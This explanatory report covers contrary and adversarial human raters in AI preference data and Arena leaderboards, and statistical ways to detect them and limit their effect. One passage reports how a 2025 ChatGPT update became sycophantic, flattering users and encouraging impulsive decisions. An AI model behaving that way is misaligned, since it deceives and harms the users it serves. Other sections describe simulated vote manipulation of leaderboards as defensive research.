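Ju and colleagues also studied real conversations with BlenderBot 3, Meta's public chatbot. Crowdworkers judged 31% of users' messages to be poor, and 42% of those (about 13% of all messages) to be rude or inappropriate. On 527 messages from 81 conversations, scoring users as well as messages again identified bad messages better than scoring messages alone. These users hadn't labeled anything, so although the result shows that many people are rude to chatbots, it isn't evidence that they give false feedback.

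### Bad votes on Arena

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, ranks models by visitors' votes. These votes can also influence training, because Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) allows it to share conversation data with the companies whose unreleased models it tests.

Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, divided bad votes into three kinds. Apathetic votes come from people who click without caring, adversarial votes from people promoting a particular model, and arbitrary votes from people who do their best on a question with no clear answer. To measure the effect of apathy, they replaced some of 55,000 released votes on 64 models with random ones. Replacing 10% moved two of the three models they tracked by five places in the ranking.

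The random votes didn't consistently favor any model. One of the two models fell two places when 5% of the votes were random and rose five places when 10% were. Votes cast for a chosen model regardless of quality had a more predictable effect. When they made up 10% of the votes, all three models tested this way rose by at least four places. The three models appeared in less than a tenth of the data, so each had fairly few votes and its rank was easy to change.

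Models near the top of the ranking have many more votes. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) simulated an attack on a copy of the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. Raising the fifth-ranked model by one place took 322 votes, and raising it to first place took 3,127, although the model already had nearly 48,000 votes. As with preference labels, a few dishonest votes matter when two models are almost tied. Chatbot Arena said in the paper that it knew of no attempt to manipulate the real ranking.

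Contrary visitors would be less effective than these simulated attackers because they may dislike different models. Nobody knows how many such visitors there are. Zhao and colleagues found no research on what motivates the average Arena voter, so they had to assume what share of votes were bad.

Disagreement between voters is poor evidence of bad faith. In one study, four motivated computer science students rated answers to questions such as how to improve the education system, with clear criteria and unlimited time. Their agreement ranged from −0.12 to 0.27 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A contrary voter could easily go unnoticed among people who honestly disagree this much.

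### How Arena filters votes

Arena hides the models' names until after the vote and counts only votes cast while they are hidden, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Visitors may vote as often as they like. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists several further protections:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | Better detection of prompts meant to reveal a model's identity, which account for less than 4% of votes |
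| September 2025 | Removal of votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns |
| January 2026 | More consistent use of the filters across all votes, with little effect on the rankings |
| May 2026 | Corrections for two biases in votes from ordinary chats |

The September 2025 filter is meant to remove people who vote arbitrarily instead of on quality. It might catch someone who regularly picks the worse answer, since that pattern is unusual. It is less likely to catch someone who votes normally except when an answer contains a warning. The changelog does not include the number of voters removed.

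*RSI Arena* (2026) published figures for a much smaller site, which collected votes online and at an AI conference and counted a vote only if the person had had time to read both answers. After this and other checks, 1,291 of 1,685 votes (77%) remained. In a later round, 91% passed, and voters got 161 of 167 attention checks right. The rejected votes seem to reflect haste more than opposition, but the time check would not catch someone who read both answers and then chose the worse one.

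Arena's 2026 corrections address two biases unrelated to effort. Since March, it has turned 10% of ordinary chats into comparisons between two random models. In these votes, the answer on the left had an advantage, as did a model from the same organization as the one that wrote the earlier replies. Arena added a term for each bias to its Bradley-Terry formula so that neither advantage counts toward a model's score.

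### Voters who became harder to please

Arena also lets people vote that both answers are bad, an obvious choice for anyone who is fed up with AI. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes on unchanged models from May 2023 to August 2024. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs that visitors judged often in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

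Chen and colleagues followed 24,508 voter identifiers for at least a month each and found a similar rise within individual identifiers, so harsher newcomers explain only part of the change. Each identifier stands for a network address, so some may cover several people. New voters in 2024 were also harsher from their first recorded vote than new voters in 2023 had been.

Rising standards explain this better than a growing backlash against AI does. Voters seem to have come to expect what the latest models could do. People who simply resented AI should have rejected the newest models too, but the share of "both are bad" votes across all comparisons, including those with new models, rose only from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024.

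Among Arena votes that named a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. It would have moved toward 50% if more people had started picking the worse answer or clicking at random. This is good evidence against a rise in uniform inversion that year, but a small, constant share of inverters would not have produced a trend. Opposition to one style of answer would not have produced one either, if it was as common at the end of the year as at the beginning.

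### Voting against a big company

Someone who dislikes OpenAI or Google might vote against any answer that seems to come from that company's models. Hiding the models' names makes this harder, but regular visitors may recognize a model's style, and some ask the model who made it. No published study appears to have tested whether voters who guess a model's identity then vote against a dominant company.

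Arena's ordinary votes can't establish whether voters are biased against a company. If voters always penalize one company, its models look worse than they are, and a statistician can't separate the penalty from lower quality. Arena could correct for the advantage of following a related model only because the same model sometimes follows one and sometimes doesn't. Testing for bias against a company would likewise require votes on the same models from people who knew the maker and people who didn't.

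Arena has some relevant data. In one mode, visitors choose two named models and compare them. Arena leaves these votes out of its ranking but keeps them for research. If a company's models did worse when voters could see their names, that could be a sign of opposition to the company. However, people who pick the models themselves may already be fans or critics, and they ask different questions from people who compare unnamed models. A better test would show the same answers to randomly chosen voters, with and without the names. Even then, someone might mark down a named model because it has a reputation for mistakes, not because they want to oppose the company.

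The effect on the current ranking is probably small unless many voters recognize models without asking. Suppose 4% of voters know which answer comes from the biggest company, and a quarter of them vote against it regardless of its content. If the company's model would get 55% of the votes when everyone voted honestly, it would still get about 54.5%. Fans of the company would offset part of that loss.

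### Thumbs-up clicks and a flattering ChatGPT

The best-known failure of live user feedback involved excessive agreement rather than contrarianism. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

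The GPT-4o update used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an additional reward signal. OpenAI believes that the clicks and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also says that user feedback sometimes favors more agreeable answers. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought that using thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

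Tests with users didn't reveal the update's sycophancy, and OpenAI had no test specifically for it. The small group who tried the update seemed to like it. Users who enjoy flattery will approve of a flattering model in a test for the same reason that they reward it in training. OpenAI released the update even though some of its expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off.

This agrees with the laboratory evidence that raters tend to favor answers that share their views. If many users had been clicking to defy the chatbot or the company, agreeable answers should have lost votes. But the episode is weaker evidence than an experiment, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no click data that outsiders could check. A minority of users may still have clicked out of defiance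 but been outnumbered.

A user who gives every answer a thumbs-down would have little influence, because this lowers the score of all answers alike.

### Inconsistent raters who see less harm

Ghafouri and colleagues provide the clearest measurement of a one-sided error in released ratings. They looked for people who contradicted themselves in PRISM and in the harm ratings of the 100 people in PluriHarms, both of which use 100-point scales.

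The researchers first looked for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. They used software to score how similar two prompts were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. The cutoff was 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody had rated an identical prompt twice. They called a pair of ratings inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly how much an individual's scores normally vary.

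| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs rated by the same person | 683 | 673 |
| Pairs at least 15 points apart | 136 (20%) | 240 (36%) |
| Median rater's share of inconsistent pairs | 56% | 37% |

The 36% for PluriHarms probably overstates the problem. The 673 observations come from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those pairs one prompt was more harmful, so the scores should have differed. The three pairs with equivalent prompts are a cleaner test. In those pairs, the two scores were within 15 points of each other in 71% of observations and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One person scored two requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and 0.

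The less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters rated harm 13.2 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Removing the highly inconsistent raters raised the average rating and changed 18.6% of the majority verdicts. Across individuals, inconsistency and average harm ratings were strongly negatively correlated (−.65).

If the raters' errors had been evenly spread in both directions, removing the least consistent raters should not have moved the average much. A company that weighted all ratings equally would therefore have collected more lenient harm ratings than one that used only the consistent raters. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model. Some of the lenient raters may have been unsure but sincere, and a filter would discard their opinions too.

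### Why the lean doesn't prove opposition

Random clicking could produce much of the 13-point gap, though a gap in one direction could also come from people who think safety warnings are overdone. Suppose a careful rater gives prompts an average score of 75. Random clicks average 50, so someone with the same opinions who clicks at random half the time will average about 62.5. That person will also contradict himself often, so he will end up in the less consistent half with ratings about 12.5 points lower than the careful rater's.

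The top of the scale has a similar effect. A person who rates nearly everything between 90 and 100 can't score two prompts 15 points apart, so harsh raters tend to look consistent.

Carelessness probably doesn't fully explain the inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues report that people who passed attention checks were also inconsistent, and that the wording of a prompt affected how inconsistent raters were. Raters' demographics, politics and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in inconsistency, so a company couldn't easily screen for it in advance.

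Researchers can't identify contrarian raters from either dataset, because neither records whether a rater thought a prompt was harmful but called it harmless anyway. A rater who called every prompt harmless to mock the researchers would pass the filter, since consistency checks don't catch people who are consistently contrarian. If a rater did this only occasionally, they would look inconsistent and lenient, like the careless rater in the example.

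### What released datasets leave out

Most preference datasets can't be used for the tests that Ghafouri and colleagues ran. They chose PRISM and PluriHarms because both include repeated ratings of similar things by the same person, which the more widely used datasets seldom record.

The Arena log that Chen and colleagues used has coded voter identifiers but no prompts or answers, so nobody can use it to check whether a voter was punishing warnings or refusals. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) describes a later release of about 136,000 votes on 53 models, cast from April to July 2025. The Arena dataset analyzed in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) has no voter identifiers, and one person may have cast several of the votes.

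Repeated judgments are also missing. Visitors bring their own questions, and *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) notes that each prompt gets only one judgment. So a vote against a cautious answer can't be compared with other people's votes on the same pair, or with the same person's vote a week later.

Arena has a good reason to hold back identifiers. People tell chatbots about their health, work and relationships, and linking all of one person's conversations could reveal who they are. Arena promises to remove identifying details before it shares anything. A company could run the same checks privately on its own contractors, whose accounts it already tracks, by giving them some comparisons a second time.

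If a dataset includes rater identifiers, text and multiple comparisons per person, researchers could find people who repeatedly vote against the same kind of answer. To tell whether those votes were contrarian, they would also need to know what the voters thought the company or the majority wanted.

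## Detecting contrary raters

A company that tracks its raters and controls what they judge can usually find one who inverts every vote. A rater who opposes only one kind of answer is much harder to find, because the company has to work out why he voted as he did.

### Agreement and gold items

The simplest check is to give several people the same comparisons and count how often each sides with the others. Suppose honest raters pick the generally preferred answer 80% of the time. Two of them will agree on 68% of comparisons, because both pick the preferred answer 64% of the time and both pick the other one 4% of the time. A rater who always reverses his honest choice picks the preferred answer 20% of the time, so he agrees with an honest rater on 32%. Someone who clicks at random agrees on 50%. Over 100 shared comparisons, chance typically moves these figures by about 5 points, so the three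 kinds of rater are easy to tell apart.

Agreement only shows whether a rater is like the others. If a whole team resents the same rule, its members will agree with each other, and a newcomer who follows the rule will look unreliable. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make the same point about distress, which agreement checks would miss if it affected most raters the same way.

Companies can also insert gold items, whose correct answers they already know. Out of 20 easy ones, a careful rater might get 18 right, one who clicks at random about 10, and one who inverts their answers about 2.

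*Play Favorites* (2025), a study of bias in AI judges, had three trained in-house raters score each answer, and all three gave the same score 81% of the time. A more experienced team separately rated 210 of the answers, and the ordinary raters matched that team's ratings 91% of the time on average. The researchers also removed anyone who repeatedly failed attention checks and had other people redo their work.

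Gold items work best when they look like ordinary comparisons. In an experiment with 90 people on Prolific, *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) compared realistic gold items with questions that told people what to answer. The realistic items were better at identifying people who rated the other comparisons accurately. Contrary raters also know to behave when a test is obvious, and honest people may fail it on purpose out of annoyance, as some survey respondents do.

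The larger problem is that many comparisons have no correct answer, as *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out. Companies therefore have to draw gold items from clear-cut cases, and a targeted opponent gets most of those right. A company could write some gold items in which the kind of answer he dislikes is plainly better, such as a question about a dangerous drug where only one answer includes the necessary warning. A rater who gets 19 of 20 ordinary gold items right but only 10 of 20 of these deserves a closer look. But a mild opponent may accept a warning that could save a life and still reject every warning in close comparisons, where his vote matters most.

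### Estimating accuracy without known answers

A company can also estimate raters' accuracy without gold items. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a method for doing this with medical records, where several people may record the same fact about a patient differently and nobody knows who is right.

When applied to preference labels, the method usually starts by treating the majority's choice in each comparison as the better answer. It then calculates how often each rater made that choice. Next, it estimates again which answer is better, giving more weight to the raters who seem more accurate. It recalculates each rater's accuracy from the new estimates and repeats both steps until the numbers barely change.

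If raters make mistakes independently and are right with a known probability *p*, the best weight for a vote is the log-odds of its being right:

$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit this rule to a 1982 paper by Nitzan and Paroush. It gives the following weights:

| Rater | How often right | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | +2.2 |
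| Mediocre | 60% | +0.4 |
| Random clicker | 50% | 0 |
| Uniform inverter | 10% | −2.2 |

A rater who is right 10% of the time is therefore as informative as one who is right 90% of the time, as long as the company knows which is which. Suppose two mediocre raters and the inverter all vote for answer A. Their weights add up to about −1.4, so there is an 80% probability that B is the better answer.

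Raykar and Yu (2012), in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, designed a score to identify raters who click at random, whose labels give the company no information. It adds the share of comparisons in which a rater picks A when A is better to the share in which the rater picks B when B is better, subtracts 1 and squares the result. A rater who is right 90% of the time on both kinds scores 0.64, and so does one who is right 10% of the time. Someone who clicks the left-hand answer 80% of the time regardless of content scores zero. Raykar and Yu deliberately don't count raters who consistently pick the worse answer as spammers, because the Dawid-Skene method can reverse their labels.

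A simulation in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) shows how much this can help. It had twelve simulated annotators, two of them adversarial, and gave each item three labels:

| Method | Correct with two adversaries | Correct with two mediocre annotators instead |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 81.2% | 85.4% |
| Dawid-Skene | 88.2% | 88.7% |

The adversaries reduced the accuracy of majority vote by about 4 percentage points, but that of Dawid-Skene by only half a point. Real preference data would be less tidy than these data, in which the items had true answers and the annotators' errors followed simple rules.

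The method can also get everything backward, because the data would look the same if every answer it labels better were worse and every rater it labels accurate were an inverter. Starting from the majority vote normally leads to the right solution, but not if most raters are inverters. A few gold items, whose correct answers are already known, would show which solution is right.

### When each comparison has only one label

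The Dawid-Skene method needs several labels per comparison, and many preference datasets have only one. Researchers can still estimate rater quality if the same item appears in many comparisons. *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting* (Chen, Bennett and colleagues, 2013) estimates each rater's quality and the ranking of the items together. Raters who keep voting against items that usually win receive lower quality estimates.

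In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) used the extended Bradley-Terry model to estimate each rater's reliability, β, from the comparisons themselves. They tested it on 250,249 judgments by 4,091 people about which of two faces was older, where the true ages were known.

At first, the model that estimated reliability did barely better than the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, putting 79.2% of pairs in the right order compared with 79.0%. One likely reason for the small difference is that the dataset's makers had already removed people who failed gold items with a large age gap. Shejole and colleagues then added simulated bad raters until these made up 44% of the total. Some chose at random, some always picked the same side, and some inverted their answers. The models that estimated reliability remained the most accurate, while the ordinary model's accuracy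 fell sharply.

Each face appeared in about 55 comparisons on average, but an AI answer often appears in just one. A company would therefore have to collect extra labels or rely on a reward model to judge which answers are similar.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applied the Dawid-Skene approach to MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 people judged 10,461 pairs of AI answers, with several people judging each pair. The raters' estimated accuracy averaged about 65%, compared with 33% for someone choosing at random among A, B and a tie. A few people scored below 40%, but mainly because they had labeled too few comparisons for a stable estimate. A low score is therefore weak evidence of sabotage unless the rater has labeled many comparisons.

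Huang and colleagues also used HelpSteer2, which doesn't identify its raters, so they had to treat all labels at the same position in the list as if they came from one person.

### Why targeted opposition escapes

These methods work on inverters because inverters are wrong about everything. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains that the usual Dawid-Skene model assumes that a rater behaves the same way throughout and that raters' errors are independent once the true answer is fixed. A targeted opponent fits neither this model nor the extended Bradley-Terry model, whose β Liu and colleagues describe as fixed across all contexts.

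Suppose a rater judges 100 comparisons, and in ten of them only one answer contains a warning. Honest raters agree with the majority 80% of the time on the other 90, and 60% of them prefer the answer with the warning on the ten. An honest rater will then agree with the majority on about 78 of the 100. A rater who votes like the others but always rejects the answer with the warning will agree on about 72. Nearly one honest rater in ten would score that low by chance.

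The company could examine the ten comparisons separately, for example with one of the statistical models that let a worker's reliability vary with the type of task. It would then see that this rater rejected all ten warnings. But 40% of honest votes also went against the warnings. If those votes came from people who always find warnings tiresome, four in ten honest raters have the same record as the opponent.

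More flexible models have the same problem. Shejole and colleagues describe one called BARP, which estimates how much each rater favors or penalizes a group of items. This estimate is almost exactly the fixed penalty used earlier to describe targeted opposition. BARP could estimate that a rater takes 1.5 points off every answer with a warning, but not whether he does so out of taste or spite.

Other researchers have tried to assume less about how bad raters behave. *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman, 2017) looks for adversaries who needn't follow any particular statistical model. *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries* (Kleindessner and Awasthi, 2018) allows almost half the workers to choose which tasks to get wrong, and even to coordinate. But it assumes that the remaining workers make independent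 errors at the same rate on every task. Honest raters who disagree about warnings violate that assumption, so the method could mistake a group of sincere dissenters for colluding adversaries.

*Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues, 2019) takes an approach that is easier to adapt. Its model estimates how strongly each worker reacts to irrelevant features of the task, such as an item's position on the screen. A company could add a message about which answer it prefers as another feature and measure how each rater reacts to it.

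### A randomized cue

The company can distinguish sincere dissenters from raters who oppose it by changing what raters believe it wants. A sincere dissenter rejects warnings whether or not the company likes them, while a rater who opposes the company rejects them because he thinks the company likes them.

For each comparison, the company first notes which answer it favors. On a random half of the comparisons, it shows the rater a message such as "Our research team prefers the answer on the left." It then subtracts the share of favored answers the rater chose without the message from the share he chose with it:

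| Rater | Chose the favored answer without the message | Chose it with the message | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere dissenter | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Rater who wants to please | 50% | 75% | +0.25 |
| Rater who opposes the company | 50% | 20% | −0.30 |

The message could instead attribute the preference to the model or to most users. A rater who reacts only when it is attributed to most users is probably an anticonformist with no grudge against the company.

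The closest precedent is an experiment in which de Quidt and colleagues had people play the same game without a request and then with one. Their bounding method only needs people to comply on average, whereas a company looking for individual defiers needs many choices from each person. Randomly mixing comparisons with and without a request also makes someone who changes his mind less likely to look like a defier. Nobody appears to have published such a test with preference labels.

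With 50 comparisons of each kind and a rater who chooses the favored answer about half the time, the standard error of the shift (its typical chance error) is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{50} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{50}} = 0.10$$

A shift of −0.30 is three standard errors from zero, which would happen by chance to only about one unaffected rater in 700. But a company that waited for a shift that large would miss half of the raters whose true shift is −0.30. If it instead flagged everyone below about −0.20, it would catch nearly nine in ten of them, but it would also flag 2.5% of unaffected raters, or about five out of 200.

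If ten contrary raters work alongside the 200 unaffected ones, the company would flag about nine contrary raters and five unaffected ones. Testing those 14 people again with new comparisons would probably clear all five unaffected raters and still flag seven or eight of the contrary ones. Milder opposition is harder to detect, since a rater with a true shift of −0.10 has only about a 16% chance of falling below the threshold in one test.

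The company can also use the spread of shifts across the whole group to detect that some raters are affected, without accusing anyone. Suppose 5% of raters have a true shift of −0.30, 15% have a true shift of +0.20, and the rest are unaffected. The average shift is only +0.015, which looks like no effect. But the standard deviation of the measured shifts would be about 0.14 instead of the 0.10 expected from chance alone, and with several hundred raters that difference would be clear.

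### What a negative shift can mean

As in the demand experiments, a rater who moves away from the favored answer may suspect a trick or be overcorrecting rather than want to oppose anyone. Asking flagged raters what they thought the message was for would help tell these reasons apart, if they answer honestly.

The test can also miss a determined opponent who already knows from the guidelines that the company likes caution. He will vote against cautious answers with or without the message, so his shift will be zero. To catch him, the company would have to tell raters on some comparisons that it prefers the blunt answer. An opponent should then start voting for caution, while a sincere dissenter should keep choosing the blunt answer.

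That message might be a lie, and a company that lies to its raters gives them good reason to distrust it. It could avoid lying by using only comparisons in which its guidelines favor the blunt answer, such as one between a harmless joke and a cautious model's refusal to tell it. It could also report how earlier raters voted. But a sensible rater may treat other people's votes as evidence about which answer is better, which would push his shift upward and could hide mild opposition.

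The messages also contaminate the labels. A company shouldn't train a model on votes it has just tried to influence, so testing 200 raters would use up 10,000 labels, which cost $50,000 at $5 per comparison. The messages can affect votes cast without one too, because a rater who has seen twenty messages in favor of caution can guess what the next one would say. This would also make the measured shift too small. De Quidt and colleagues warn that when people make the same choice with and without a request, they can tell that the researchers are studying the request.

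For these reasons, the test suits an occasional audit of comparisons set aside for the purpose better than it suits routine monitoring.

### Checks that point to other causes

Before a company suspects a rater of opposition, it can use cheaper checks to look for more common problems. Ghafouri and colleagues, whose consistency tests found so many contradictory ratings, match several of these checks to the kind of unreliable answer each can detect. The last column adds the contrary raters whom each check would miss:

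| Check | What it can reveal | Contrary raters it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The same comparison weeks later | Non-attitudes and careless clicks | Those who oppose the same thing every time |
| The same answers with left and right swapped | A habit of clicking one side | Those who vote on content |
| The same question in different words | Preferences formed on the spot | Those who recognize the disliked kind of answer in any wording |
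| Labels before and after a change in rules or pay | A reaction to the change | Those who were contrary from the start |
| Written reasons | Misreadings and objections to tone | Those who can invent a plausible reason |
| Questions after the job | What the rater thought the company wanted | Those who hide what they thought |

Repeating every comparison would double the cost of labeling. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating a small subset instead, though they say nobody yet knows how small it can be.

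A change over time can reveal more than a single contradiction. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists drift in raters' labels as a common source of error and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits. Suppose a vendor cuts raters' pay in March but keeps the guidelines the same, and the same people judge similar sets of calibration comparisons in February and April. If they get worse at everything, they are probably trying less hard. If they still spot the code that crashes but now choose cautious answers 45% of the time instead of 60%, some of them may be retaliating.

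After a new rule about caution, the same shift could just mean that raters are following the rule. Comparing them with a team that the change didn't affect would help rule out other causes, such as a news story about a chatbot that refused to help someone. The company also needs to know who gave each label and when, because otherwise it can't tell whether raters changed their minds or different people took over.

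Written reasons help most with honest raters. A rater who rejects a warning and writes "sounds like it's scolding me" has told the company that tone is the problem. A rater who writes "doesn't mention the dose" about an answer that does has misread it. But reasons are poor evidence of motive. People in Wu's experiment readily explained choices they hadn't made, and a saboteur can make up a reason for a vote he doesn't believe in.

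Questions after the job can at least show whether a rater could have opposed the company's aim. De Quidt and colleagues asked participants what result they thought the researchers wanted. Among those who answered correctly, people asked to go high and people asked to go low differed by about one standard deviation, while those who answered incorrectly had hardly responded to the requests. A rater who doesn't know what the company wants is therefore unlikely to be opposing it systematically, although he might be opposing something he wrongly imagines it wants. De Quidt and colleagues caution that people may also answer such questions to please the researchers. Contractors have even more reason to be careful, since they could lose their jobs for admitting to sabotage.

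### Why most flagged raters may be honest

If few raters are contrary, even a fairly good test will wrongly flag many raters. Suppose 50 of a company's 1,000 raters are contrary, and a test catches 80% of them but also flags 10% of everyone else. The test will flag 40 contrary raters and 95 others, so about 70% of the people it flags are not contrary.

In general, if π is the share of raters who are contrary, *s* the share of them that the test catches and *f* the share of other raters that it flags by mistake, the proportion of flagged raters who really are contrary is

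$$\frac{s\pi}{s\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

Reducing mistaken flags makes a large difference, as these figures for a test that catches 80% of contrary raters show:

| Share of raters who are contrary | Flagged raters who are contrary, if the test flags 10% of others | If it flags 2.5% of others |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 24% |
| 5% | 30% | 63% |
| 10% | 47% | 78% |

Combining two tests helps only if they make different mistakes. If each test independently flags 10% of honest raters, only 1% will fail both. But a rater who sincerely dislikes warnings will disagree with the majority about them and also miss gold items whose correct answers favor them, so the second test adds little. The cue test is a better second test because his ratings should barely shift in response to the cue.

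Removing every flagged rater could also distort the data. Suppose 190 of the 950 honest raters in the example, or 20%, prefer blunt answers, and all 95 mistaken flags fall on them. Removing everyone flagged would eliminate 40 saboteurs, but also half of the honest raters who hold this minority view, reducing their share of the honest raters to 11%.

A company can use the same test more safely to estimate how many of its raters are contrary. If the test flags 13.5% of raters, the formula for the flagged share, *sπ* + *f*(1 − π), implies that 5% are contrary. This estimate depends heavily on knowing the test's error rates. If the test flags 12% of honest raters instead of 10%, the same result implies that only about 2% are contrary.

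Those error rates are hard to measure because no company has published data from confirmed contrary raters on which to try a test. A company could pay some trusted raters to imitate contrary ones, for example by secretly voting against cautious answers for a week, and see how many of them its test detects. Real contrary raters might behave differently from paid imitators, but the company would at least find out whether its test can detect the easy cases.

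## Preventing contrary ratings and limiting their effect

Testing individual raters can catch some contrary ones, but it also flags honest people. Companies therefore have good reason to prevent opposition and to limit the effect of the contrary labels that remain.

### Giving raters less to oppose

Raters can vote against the company's favored answer only if they can tell which one it is. The company can make this harder by removing model names, showing the answers in random order and not telling raters which version it hopes to release. De Quidt and colleagues' results suggest this would help, since participants who guessed the researchers' aim wrongly hardly reacted to the requests. Hiding the aim would also stop eager raters from voting for whatever they think the company likes. These raters probably outnumber contrary ones, so the company's favored answers could do worse, but the results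 would be closer to what raters think. Some contrary raters will still guess, but without clear cues their guesses should differ more, so their votes would partly cancel out.

A company can't hide its standards completely, because raters need to know how to judge, but it can word the task neutrally. If raters are told "Check whether each answer gives the maximum dose", they only have to report a fact, whereas "we want safer answers" reveals the company's goal. The company then decides how much the dose should count, and a contrary rater has to state something false, which the company can catch with a gold item. This won't work for qualities such as kindness, where raters have no fact to report.

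Reactance theory suggests that people will comply more if reminded that they may refuse. Someone asking a stranger for bus fare might add, "But you are free to accept or refuse." *The Effectiveness of the “But-you-are-free” technique* (Fillon, Souchet and colleagues, 2023) combined 52 experiments with 19,528 participants. On average, the reminder increased compliance by 0.44 standard deviations, so a random person who heard it would be more compliant than one who didn't about 62% of the time. But only seven studies had a low risk of bias, and their average effect was 0.11, with a margin of error that included zero. Fillon and colleagues also estimated that only 6% of such studies would find a statistically significant effect, barely more than the 5% expected if the technique did nothing.

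The reminder worked better face to face than in other settings, but AI raters usually work through a website. The experiments also measured whether people did what someone asked, whereas a company needs raters to say what they honestly think, not to become more willing to pick its favorite.

Letting raters abstain might reduce contrary ratings more than a sentence about freedom would. Someone who objects to a rule could skip the comparison and explain why, instead of protesting with a false label. The company would have to pay the same for skipped comparisons, so that raters have no reason to guess, and watch for people who skip everything difficult. Nobody appears to have tested whether an option to abstain reduces contrary ratings. Explaining quality checks has better support, since it raised the pass rate in the experiment by Silber and colleagues.

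Companies can also remove some of the grievances, for example by paying raters for time spent waiting for tasks and telling them why their accounts were closed. Raters deserve this anyway. No company has published labels from before and after such a change, so its effect on contrary ratings is unknown.

### Teaching people how to choose

A company can train raters to judge the way it wants instead of hiding what it wants from them. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tried to get people to compare options the way a training formula assumes. Participants compared short routes taken by a delivery vehicle in a simple computer game. Each move subtracted one point, each coin added one, and reaching the destination added 50.

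Suppose one route collects coins while heading away from the destination, and another heads straight for it but doesn't arrive yet. The first has earned more points so far, but the second shows better decisions. The researchers tried to steer some people toward judging by points and others toward judging by decisions:

| Method | People per group | Did choices shift toward points? | Did they shift toward decisions? |
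|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the relevant number for each route | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training them in one game and testing them in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Rewording the question | 9 | Slightly | Not reliably |

The rewording replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with a question about either "immediate outcomes" or "better decision-making." In a version of the game that involved chance, another question was meant to encourage a third way of judging, but the only reliable shift it produced was toward judging by decisions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate the quality of decisions and then learning a new game tired people out.

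This kind of steering could provoke reactance, but the experiments were a poor test of that because they measured how well people's choices fitted each rule, not whether anyone resented it. Choices usually moved in the intended direction, so defiance can't have been the main response, but one defiant person in a group of ten would be easy to miss. In the smaller experiments, the researchers also replaced people who seemed inattentive or confused about the task, which could have removed someone who was being difficult on purpose.

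The game also gave people little to resent, because the researchers supplied the point values and nobody had to give up an opinion. A nurse who must prefer answers with warnings she considers useless has more reason to feel pushed. A company could test for reactance by giving half its raters a forceful version of a rule and the other half the same rule with an explanation. If the first group then voted against the company's preferences more often on comparisons that the rule didn't cover, the forceful wording probably provoked reactance.

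### Losses that allow for flipped labels

Developers can also change how a model learns from labels. Weighting raters by their estimated reliability works well against uniform inversion, as the Dawid-Skene simulation showed. Other methods change the loss, the quantity that training minimizes.

Several of these methods build on direct preference optimization (DPO), which does without a separate reward model. The score of an answer *y* to a prompt *x* depends on how much more likely the model is to write it than it was before this training:

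$$\hat r(x,y) = \lambda \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

As before, π is the model in training, π<sub>ref</sub> is the starting model and λ is the strength of the drift penalty. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the gap between two scores into *p*, the probability of the rater's recorded choice. The loss is −ln *p*, so the labels to which the model assigns the lowest probability affect training most. This is a weakness if those labels are the dishonest ones.

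The flipping-aware version of DPO in *When Human Preferences Flip* adds a probability ε (epsilon) that something reversed the rater's real preference before it reached the dataset:

$$-\ln\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)\big]$$

Suppose the model gives a recorded choice a probability *p* of 5%. In ordinary DPO, the label's pull is 1 − *p*, or 0.95. If ε is 0.2, the pull falls to about 0.12. At an ε of 0.5 the label has no effect, and above 0.5 the method trains the model toward the answer the rater rejected.

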